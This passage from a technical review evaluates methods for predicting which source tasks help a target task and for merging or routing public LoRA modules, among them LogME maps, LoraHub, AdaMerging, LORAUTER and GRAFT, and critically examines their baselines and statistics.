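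They started from LogME, an existing score for how well a linear model could predict the target's labels from a source model's embeddings. It needs the source model but not its training data. This can be an advantage, because *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate such scores, warns that methods based on source data are unreliable when the source and target datasets are very different. But LogME requires running the target's texts through every source model.

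Schulte and colleagues replaced each source model with an embedding space map, a single linear layer φ that imitates the effect of fine-tuning:

φ(f_0(x)) ≈ f_T(x)

Here f_0(x) is the pretrained model's embedding of text x, and f_T(x) is the embedding from the model fine-tuned on source task T. The map has under 0.6 million parameters, while the model has 110 million. For a new target, the pretrained model embeds the texts once, each map transforms those embeddings, and LogME scores each transformed set.

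| Ranking | Regret@5 (%) | Time per source (ms) | Storage per source (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogME with the source models | 0.69 | 4,501 | 639 |
| LogME with embedding space maps | 2.95 | 423 | 2 |
| Overlap in vocabulary | 5.34 | 8,579 | 5 |
| Text embeddings | 8.37 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Task embeddings | 9.31 | 2,767 | 639 |

The maps were ten times as fast but somewhat less accurate. They ranked the best source in the top five for four of the eight targets, but some of these successes were easy. For PAWS-X, a paraphrase task, they ranked the English PAWS dataset first, which is nearly the same data as the target, also in English. The next nine sources scored between 53 and 56, while translated versions of PAWS-X, which scored between 82 and 86, ranked below 300th.

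The maps also missed useful NLI sources for a Japanese sentence-similarity task. Eight of the ten best sources were NLI datasets, in Japanese, Chinese, Persian and other languages, but the maps ranked all eight between 653rd and 1,060th. A linear map of the final embedding may lose whatever makes NLI helpful here, though Schulte and colleagues did not test why the maps ranked these sources so low.

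Some of the regret may come from noise in the scores rather than from poor predictions. The scores for an emotion recognition target, for example, were measured on a validation set of 374 tweets, where the standard error is more than two points. The highest of 1,553 such scores is probably high partly because of luck, which no method could predict. Luck may also explain why a list of Gucci product prices ranked tenth among all sources for a target about gender in text.

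### Forecasts for larger models

In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) developed the short trial into a way to predict how a single training run will turn out for a model with billions of parameters. They trained LoRAs for Qwen2.5-7B in more than 1,300 runs with different datasets and settings, and measured each one's score on MMLU. Their predictor, a set of decision trees, uses 14 measurements of the dataset (such as the share of near-duplicates) and ten from the first 100 training steps (such as how steady the loss is).

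On 370 runs that the predictor had not seen, its typical error was 1.47 points. Using only the dataset measurements gave an error of 3.50, and using only the short trial gave 3.38, so each adds information the other lacks. The predictor needs many finished runs and must be retrained for each pretrained model. With 400 runs on Llama-3-8B, the error was 5.02 points. It also predicts a run's final result, not how much a target would gain from training on a particular source first.

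Krishna and colleagues instead looked for patterns among LoRAs that had already been trained. They took a table of results for 11 model versions on ten test tasks and applied principal component analysis, which replaces many columns with a few combinations that account for most of the variation. Four components explained about 75% of the variance, and the researchers interpreted them as reasoning, sentiment, general language understanding and arithmetic with large numbers. But four components would explain roughly 80% of the variance in a table of random numbers this size, so the 75% is not evidence that LoRAs differ in four underlying abilities.

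The same study gives a reason to doubt that text similarity predicts a good source when there is no training on the target. MNLI's texts were very similar to those of a maths dataset, but the MNLI LoRA did not help with maths problems. A LoRA trained on Flipkart reviews, which are very different in style, raised GSM8K accuracy from 9.78% to 14.59%.

In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) forecast such side effects in two steps from the model's internal representations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each representation as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept.

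1. Put two solved examples from the training data in the prompt, and find the 100 features that change most compared with a prompt without them. These stand in for the features that fine-tuning would change.
2. Take questions from another domain, add five solved examples from that domain to the prompt, and add up how much the same 100 features change. A higher total means a larger expected effect on that domain.

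For Qwen2.5-7B, 57 of the 100 features from the first step were also among the 100 that changed most in actual fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 817 maths problems and measured the change in score on other subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The correlations between the forecast and actual changes were 0.78, 0.81 and 0.77, respectively. On Qwen, the correlation was 0.77 when the training data was program code and 0.71 when it was health conversations. For the maths data, similarity between the representations of the training data and the other subjects had a correlation of only 0.11 with the actual change on Qwen.

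These correlations leave more than a third of the variance unexplained. The test also used only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to raise a correlation. Engineering fell by 9 to 12 points in all three models, and on Gemma it fell more than twice as much as any other subject, so Engineering alone may account for much of the fit.

The score also predicts only the size of a change, not whether it is a gain or a loss. Almost every subject got worse after the maths training, so in practice Zhang and colleagues were predicting damage. These predictions can help someone decide which subjects need extra training data to protect them, and Zhang and colleagues used them that way for engineering and law. But the score can't identify a helpful source, because a very harmful source would also score high.

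For reinforcement learning on maths problems, the forecast correlated only weakly with the actual changes. The solved examples in the prompt were a poor guide to which features would change. The correlation became strong when Zhang and colleagues used the features that had actually changed, but finding those features requires training the model first.

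## Reuse from large collections of LoRA modules

Most predictors try to identify one good source for a target. Current methods more often combine several modules from a pool, so a single poor choice matters less. The pools are large. The Hugging Face Hub hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRAs, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026). In *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) counted more than 2,300 for LLaMA-2-7B alone. Most come from individual users, who often publish little about the training data.

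Merging methods choose one set of coefficients for the target task and use it to add the LoRAs into a single update, while routing methods choose LoRAs separately for each input or even each token.

### Merging with tuned coefficients

A merged model replaces each weight matrix W with

W′ = W + α_1s_1B_1A_1 + … + α_ks_kB_kA_k

where B_i and A_i are the thin matrices of LoRA i, s_i is its fixed scaling factor, and α_i is the coefficient to tune. W′ is the same size as W, so the merged model runs as fast as the original however many LoRAs went into it. A fusion layer, in contrast, has to run every module. The price is that the coefficients are the same for every input. A method can use one coefficient per LoRA, or a separate one for each layer or each weight matrix.

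*LoraHub* sets the coefficients with only five labelled examples. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained LoRAs for FLAN-T5-large, a Google model that already follows instructions, on tasks from a set of nearly 200. For each target, they drew 20 of these LoRAs at random. A search algorithm then runs for 40 rounds, proposing coefficients, measuring the loss on the five examples and adjusting its proposals. The search computes no gradients, so it uses about 5 GB of memory, compared with about 34 GB for training a LoRA.

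LoraHub departs from the formula above by summing the thin matrices separately:

(w_1B_1 + … + w_kB_k)(w_1A_1 + … + w_kA_k)

Multiplying this out gives each LoRA's own update with the coefficient w_i², plus cross terms such as w_1w_2B_1A_2, which pair one task's B with another task's A. With 20 LoRAs there are 380 cross terms. Because of the squares, LoraHub's weights are not shares of influence. A weight of 0.5 applies a LoRA's own update at a quarter of its strength, and a weight of −1 adds that update in full instead of subtracting it.

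*AdaMerging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tunes the coefficients without labels, by lowering the entropy of the model's predictions on test inputs. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers and low when it is confident. A model can be confident and wrong, but across the paper's eight image classification tasks, entropy had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the loss. The method was designed for whole fine-tuned models, so the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights takes the place of s_iB_iA_i.

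Yang and colleagues merged eight models, each fine-tuned on a different task, into one model that does all the tasks. The merged model averaged 69.1% accuracy with the same coefficient for every task, 71.1% with one coefficient per task, and 80.1% with one per task and layer. The eight separate models averaged 90.5%.

They also merged models for six tasks and tested the merged model on the other two. On handwritten digits and satellite images, it averaged 70.0%, against 47.0% for the pretrained model. When they held out a different pair, the merged model scored 50.2% on aerial photographs, below the pretrained model's 60.7%, so borrowing from other tasks can lower performance even with tuned coefficients.

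### Choosing modules for each input

Arrow, the routing method in *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs* (2024), makes its choice separately for every token and layer, as a fusion layer does, but without any training. For each LoRA it computes the first right singular vector of the update BA. This is the direction in which an input vector produces the largest output from that LoRA. The score of LoRA i for a token h is

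score_i = |v_i · h|

where v_i is the singular vector. The absolute value is necessary because a singular vector's sign is arbitrary. Arrow keeps the k LoRAs with the highest scores and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. The method assumes that a LoRA responds most strongly to the kind of input it was trained on.

*LoRAWeaver* selects LoRAs by the direction of their output rather than its strength. At each layer, it stores each LoRA's average output direction on 20 examples from that LoRA's training data. It then runs a new query through every LoRA, compares each output's direction with the stored average by cosine similarity, and mixes the three closest LoRAs. With the target task's own LoRA withheld, this scored 47.7 on LLaMA-2-7B. Comparing queries and tasks in the base model's representations, before applying any LoRA, scored 39.5. With the target's own LoRA in the pool, choosing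 by output strength scored 13.3 points lower than choosing by direction.

LORAUTER, from Dhasade and colleagues, matches each query with similar known tasks and uses the LoRAs that work best on them. It first finds the LoRA that scores best on each task, using up to 200 labelled validation examples per task. To save computation, it tries all the LoRAs on a few examples, drops the weaker ones, and tests the rest on more examples. A text encoder then matches each new query with the three most similar tasks, and the system mixes their LoRAs in proportion to the similarity. The encoder comes from an earlier method, LoRARetriever, whose developers trained it for this kind of matching.

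Both 2026 studies used the same 48 language tasks, each with its own LoRA, and tested what happens when that LoRA is missing. The table gives scores as a percentage of what a task's own LoRA achieves by itself. Dhasade and colleagues calculated this percentage for each group of tasks and then averaged the percentages, while the LoRAWeaver figures are ratios of average scores, so small differences between the two methods mean little.

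| Method and base model | Own LoRA withheld | Own LoRA in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| LORAUTER, LLaMA-2-7B | 88.4 | 101.2 |
| LORAUTER, LLaMA-2-13B | 86.8 | 98.8 |
| LoRAWeaver, LLaMA-2-7B | 82 | 86 |
| LoRAWeaver, LLaMA-2-13B | 87 | 91 |

When LORAUTER could also use validation examples from the target, it reached 92.7% on the smaller model and 91.1% on the larger, still without the target's own LoRA. Using a single LoRA for each query instead of mixing three lowered the first figure in the table from 88.4% to 81.8%.

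These percentages do not show how much the borrowed LoRAs added, because the comparison lacks the base model's score without any LoRA. The 48 tasks fall into ten groups, such as NLI and translation, so withholding one task's LoRA usually leaves LoRAs for similar tasks in the pool. The drop in score was large where the remaining LoRAs were a poor substitute. On reading comprehension with commonsense questions, LoRAWeaver scored 39 on the smaller model, while the tasks' own LoRAs scored 71.

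LoRAWeaver's tests on other tasks include the base model. On MMLU, LLaMA-2-7B scored 30.2% without a LoRA and 47.9% with LoRAWeaver. But all seven routing methods in that comparison scored between 42% and 49%, although they choose LoRAs in different ways, so most of the gain probably came from something that many LoRAs in the pool share, such as training in answering instructions in the expected form. On BIG-Bench Hard, LoRAWeaver scored only 40.5%, compared with 39.3% for the base model.

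Dhasade and colleagues also replaced their 48 LoRAs with 1,567 public ones for LLaMA-2-7B. LORAUTER then reached 85.7% of the score of the target task's own LoRA, or 89.6% with validation examples from the target, about three points lower than with the original pool. This is encouraging for reuse, but the training data of most of the 1,567 LoRAs is unknown. Some may have been trained on the target datasets, so withholding a task's own LoRA no longer ensures that the score reflects only transfer from other tasks.

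### A test with 958 public LoRAs

Someone with enough labelled examples to tune merging coefficients could use the same examples to train a LoRA. Liu and colleagues asked whether borrowing modules adds anything to that.

They collected LoRAs that users had uploaded for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and removed those with no licence information, unusual settings or broken weights. This left 958 LoRAs, with ranks from 4 to 512. Half of the contributors had uploaded only one. The 62 target tasks included GLUE and SuperGLUE datasets, school maths, science exams, NLI in six languages, and classification of tweets and news about cryptocurrency. Each target had 100 labelled examples, 80 for training and 20 for validation.

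Before merging anything, they tested each public LoRA alone, tuning its strength on the target's 100 examples. Several improved on the base model by more than 5% in relative terms, and for most tasks at least some LoRAs helped. Very few were meaningfully better than the target's own LoRA, trained directly on those examples.

They then compared the merging methods, usually merging 30 LoRAs at a time. Their own method, found through a wide search over possible designs, takes the public LoRAs that score highest on the target's examples and tunes a separate coefficient for each LoRA and weight matrix. The older π-Tuning also trains the selected LoRAs further, together with a new one. The table gives average accuracy over the 62 tasks.

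| Method | Public LoRAs only | Own LoRA added to the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, 30 random LoRAs | 0.496 | 0.536 |
| Equal weights, all 958 | 0.495 | 0.496 |
| Arrow | 0.471 | 0.613 |
| LoraHub | 0.563 | 0.663 |
| AdaMerging | 0.652 | 0.669 |
| π-Tuning | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 0.652 | 0.675 |
| *Base model, prompted without examples* | 0.467 | |
| *Own LoRA alone* | 0.657 | |

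Every method in the table beat the base model, the better ones by a wide margin. Public LoRAs gave a gain of 18 points over the base model, but a LoRA trained on the target's own examples gave 19 points by itself. The only method that clearly beat this LoRA without having it in the pool was π-Tuning, which trains a new LoRA on the target's examples as part of its procedure.

Adding the target task's own LoRA to the pool raised the best merge to 0.675, 1.8 points above that LoRA alone. The other choices then hardly mattered. Picking the public LoRAs at random did about as well as picking those with the best scores, although careful selection had clearly helped when the target task's own LoRA was absent.

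### Random values in place of borrowed LoRAs

If random LoRAs from the pool work as well as selected ones, the borrowed LoRAs may not be contributing knowledge. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing the values in the borrowed LoRAs with random numbers of the same spread, while leaving the target task's own LoRA unchanged. They tuned the coefficients as before, and the merge scored 0.672.

Of the 1.8 points, 1.5 remained when nothing was borrowed, so at most 0.3 points can be due to what the public LoRAs had learned. This held for merges of 5, 10, 20 and 30 LoRAs.

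Liu and colleagues suggest that merging acts as regularisation, meaning it keeps the model from fitting its training examples too closely. Overfitting is a risk here because a rank-64 LoRA on seven matrices in each of this model's 32 layers has about 168 million parameters and is trained on only 80 examples. But the usual forms of regularisation did not reproduce the gain from merging. When they retrained the target task's own LoRA with several settings for dropout (randomly switching off parts of the module during training), weight decay (pulling parameters towards zero) and batch size, the best result was 0.659.

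The gain may also come from tuning the coefficients on the target's own LoRA. Tuning can weaken this LoRA's update in some weight matrices and strengthen it in others, and Frohmann and colleagues found that some adapters worked better at reduced strength. Merging 30 LoRAs with a coefficient for each weight matrix also means tuning up to 6,720 numbers, which is a second round of training on the target's data. Tuning only the 224 coefficients on the target's own LoRA, with no other LoRAs in the merge, would help separate these explanations.

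### What the coefficients track

The learned coefficients are the nearest equivalent of an activation map for merged LoRAs. Liu and colleagues recorded them for merges of 20 LoRAs, rescaled them to between 0 and 1, and converted them into shares, so an even split would give each LoRA 5%. Across the tasks, when the merge included the target task's own LoRA, that LoRA had by far the largest share.

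Without it, the public LoRA with the highest score on the target got about the same share as each of the other 19, and on some tasks LoRAs with lower scores got a larger share. The coefficients alone were therefore not enough to identify the best single source.

There are reasons to be careful with this result. The 20 LoRAs were already the top scorers out of 958, so the real differences between them may be small. They were ranked on only 100 examples, so luck probably helped the top LoRA. A module's score when used alone can also differ from its value in a mixture, as Zhu and colleagues found with their passage LoRAs.

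Even so, the result weakens the case for treating a module's weight as a measure of its usefulness. Like fusion weights, the coefficients favour the module trained on the target's own examples and do not account for the size of each module's change. The random-value test shows that a mixture can use and gain from borrowed modules that contain no knowledge of any task, which the maps cannot show.

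No such test exists for the BERT-era maps in which the MNLI adapter stood out. It would mean replacing the MNLI adapter with random values of the same size, retraining the fusion layer and comparing the scores. The result would probably be different for a target like RTE. Frohmann and colleagues gained seven points on RTE by tuning eight numbers, several times the 1.5 points that random LoRAs gave here, and their pool contained a large dataset for nearly the same task.

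### Where borrowed LoRAs did help

The same study contains evidence that real transfer is possible. Liu and colleagues replaced the public pool with LoRAs trained on the other 61 target tasks, each on 100 examples with the same recipe. They ranked these LoRAs by their scores on the target's examples and merged the best ones with the target's own LoRA. These merges were consistently better than merges with public LoRAs and improved slightly as the number of LoRAs grew.

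They then left out the most relevant in-house LoRAs, first the top 5, then the top 10, 15 and 20, each time merging the next ten. Accuracy fell at every step until it was almost the same as with random values. The benefit had come from a few closely related tasks that others could not replace.

Some of the 62 targets are very similar to each other. Six are versions of one NLI dataset in different languages, and others include an easy and a hard set of questions from the same science exams. A merge for the German NLI task can use five LoRAs trained on the same task in other languages, which is almost like having several times as many training examples.

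The step-by-step removal also shows that matching technical settings are not enough to make a module useful. All the in-house LoRAs had the same rank, target matrices and training recipe, yet some were no better than random.

Liu and colleagues suggest two interpretations of their results. One is that the public pool contains useful LoRAs, but finding them takes a better selection method. The other is that public LoRAs generally do not combine well with a target's own LoRA, because they differ in training data, settings or other respects. It is hard to tell which is right because most uploaders say little about how they made their LoRAs. Liu and colleagues also suggest that 958 LoRAs may be too few to cover 62 varied tasks, because transfer faded quickly as the tasks became less similar.

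### A second model, and ten examples

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen3-4B with 1,956 public LoRAs, and on Llama with only ten labelled examples for each target.

| Method | Qwen, public only | Qwen, own added | Llama, 10 examples, public only | Llama, 10 examples, own added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoraHub | 0.542 | 0.636 | 0.517 | 0.587 |
| AdaMerging | 0.583 | 0.639 | 0.558 | 0.557 |
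| π-Tuning | 0.253 | 0.258 | 0.546 | 0.549 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 0.657 | 0.681 | 0.578 | 0.566 |
| *Own LoRA alone* | 0.668 | | 0.546 | |

The main pattern held on Qwen. The best merge beat the target task's own LoRA by 1.3 points, and random values did almost as well as selected public LoRAs. The other methods did worse than the target's own LoRA even when the pool included it. π-Tuning fell far below the base model, which scored 0.578. Its selection rule favoured LoRAs that make large changes to the model, and their average size was more than twice that of the LoRAs other rules picked. Arrow also fell, to 0.204 with public LoRAs. Methods that rely on strong responses or large weights seem especially risky when the size of the updates in the pool is uncontrolled.

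Borrowing looks better with ten examples. The best merge beat the LoRA trained on the target task by 4.1 points, and a merge of public LoRAs alone beat it by 3.2. Public LoRAs also did better than random ones, so part of this gain must come from what they had learned. This agrees with the statistical account of small targets, in which a source helps more when the target's own data give a noisier estimate. Adding the target's own LoRA to the merge no longer helped reliably. It raised LoraHub's score by seven points but slightly lowered the scores of two other methods.

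The paper's table for these runs lists the prompted base model's score as 0.578, which is probably a copying mistake. That is Qwen's score, and Llama scored 0.467 in the main experiment. If 0.578 were correct, most of the ten-example results would be no improvement over the base model.

### Baselines in the earlier positive results

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies often overlooked the simple option of training on the target's examples. To check this for the methods described above, the table lists how much target data each method used to combine the modules and whether the researchers compared the result with a module trained on the target.

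| Study | Target data used for combining | Comparison with a module trained on the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 5 labelled examples | yes, LoRA trained on the same 5 examples | 34.7 merged, 37.7 own LoRA |
| Yang and colleagues | unlabelled test inputs | yes, models trained on the full datasets | 80.1 merged, 90.5 own models |
| LoRAWeaver, LLaMA-2-7B | none | yes, LoRAs trained for the 48 tasks | 47.7 routed, 58.2 own LoRA |
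| Dhasade and colleagues, LLaMA-2-7B | none | yes, LoRAs trained for the 48 tasks | 88.4% of the own LoRA's score |
| Dhasade and colleagues, with target validation data | up to 200 labelled examples | none trained on those examples | 92.7% of the own LoRA's score |

Liu and colleagues cite LoraHub as an example of the oversight, which is not quite fair. Huang and colleagues did train a LoRA on the same five examples and reported that it did better. It beat LoraHub on 20 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Full fine-tuning on the five examples did better still, with an average of 42.1. LoraHub needed less compute and improved on the unadapted model, which scored 27.0.

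Much of that gain may have little to do with the source tasks. About 70% of it came from three tasks on which the base model had scored 0%, 0% and 6.7%, far below chance for questions with two or three options. The base model was probably not giving answers in the required form, and almost any LoRA trained on short answers could correct that.

Huang and colleagues also ran a small version of the later coefficient test. They added a LoRA trained on WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of questions about tables, to the pool and then used that dataset as the target. LoraHub gave this LoRA the highest weight, and the merged module performed only marginally better than the LoRA alone. They took this as proof that the method finds the right module. The result also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the target's own module dominates the merge and the others add little.

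LORAUTER, in the table's last row, uses up to 200 labelled target examples to choose among LoRAs, but the study does not compare this with training a LoRA on those examples. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a LoRA trained on half that many target examples matched or beat nearly every way of combining public LoRAs. The other routing methods use no target data, so they can serve people who have none, and the useful comparison in that case is with the base model.

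### Reuse across different base models

A LoRA normally works only on the model it was trained on, because its A matrix acts on the inputs to a particular weight matrix, and those inputs differ in another model. In *GRAFT*, Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to move LoRAs from Qwen2.5-7B, a text model, to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is built on it and also takes images.

They ran the same texts through both models and recorded the inputs to each weight matrix. From these they fitted a square matrix T that converts the new model's inputs into approximately those of the old one:

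X_new T ≈ X_old

Here each row of X_new and X_old is the input for one token. The LoRA's A becomes ATᵀ, and B stays the same. Fitting T is a regression with a closed-form solution. T depends only on the two models, so one fit works for every LoRA moved between them. Dinh and colleagues then train the moved LoRA on the target's data, keeping T fixed, and multiply T into A at the end, which gives an ordinary LoRA for the new model.

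For each of ten text tasks, they searched a library of 28 public LoRAs for the one whose description best matched the task. Each task had between about 1,200 and 3,000 training examples. The baseline was a new LoRA trained on the same data from a random start, the comparison Liu and colleagues ask for. The reused LoRAs averaged 83.3% and the new ones 82.2%, a gain of 1.17 points (95% interval 0.11 to 2.23). One task, deciding whether a short story contains the answer to a question, gained 4.6 points, and the other nine gained 0.8 on average.

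The conversion accounted for only part of this. In one of the four task orders they tried, LoRAs reached 83.00% when moved without T and 83.66% when moved with it. The two models are closely related, with the same tokens and matching layers, which may be why an unconverted LoRA was already a reasonable starting point. Dinh and colleagues did not try moving LoRAs between unrelated families, such as Qwen and Llama, which would first require a way to match up their tokens and layers.

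The text comparison also changes the LoRA's size on seven of the ten tasks, where the moved LoRA had 10 million parameters and the new one 40 million. This difference could have affected the result in either direction. Dinh and colleagues avoid this problem in a second experiment on five image tasks, where they started from either LoRAs already made for Qwen2.5-VL or randomly initialised LoRAs of the same shape. The reused LoRAs averaged 78.3% and the random ones 76.2%.

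Two differences may explain why Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that random values did as well as public LoRAs. They merged LoRAs, which keeps the borrowed values fixed and adjusts only their strength, whereas Dinh and colleagues went on to train every value on the target's data. Dinh and colleagues also chose tasks for which the library already held a related LoRA, and Liu and colleagues' in-house experiment suggests that reuse depends on such a match.
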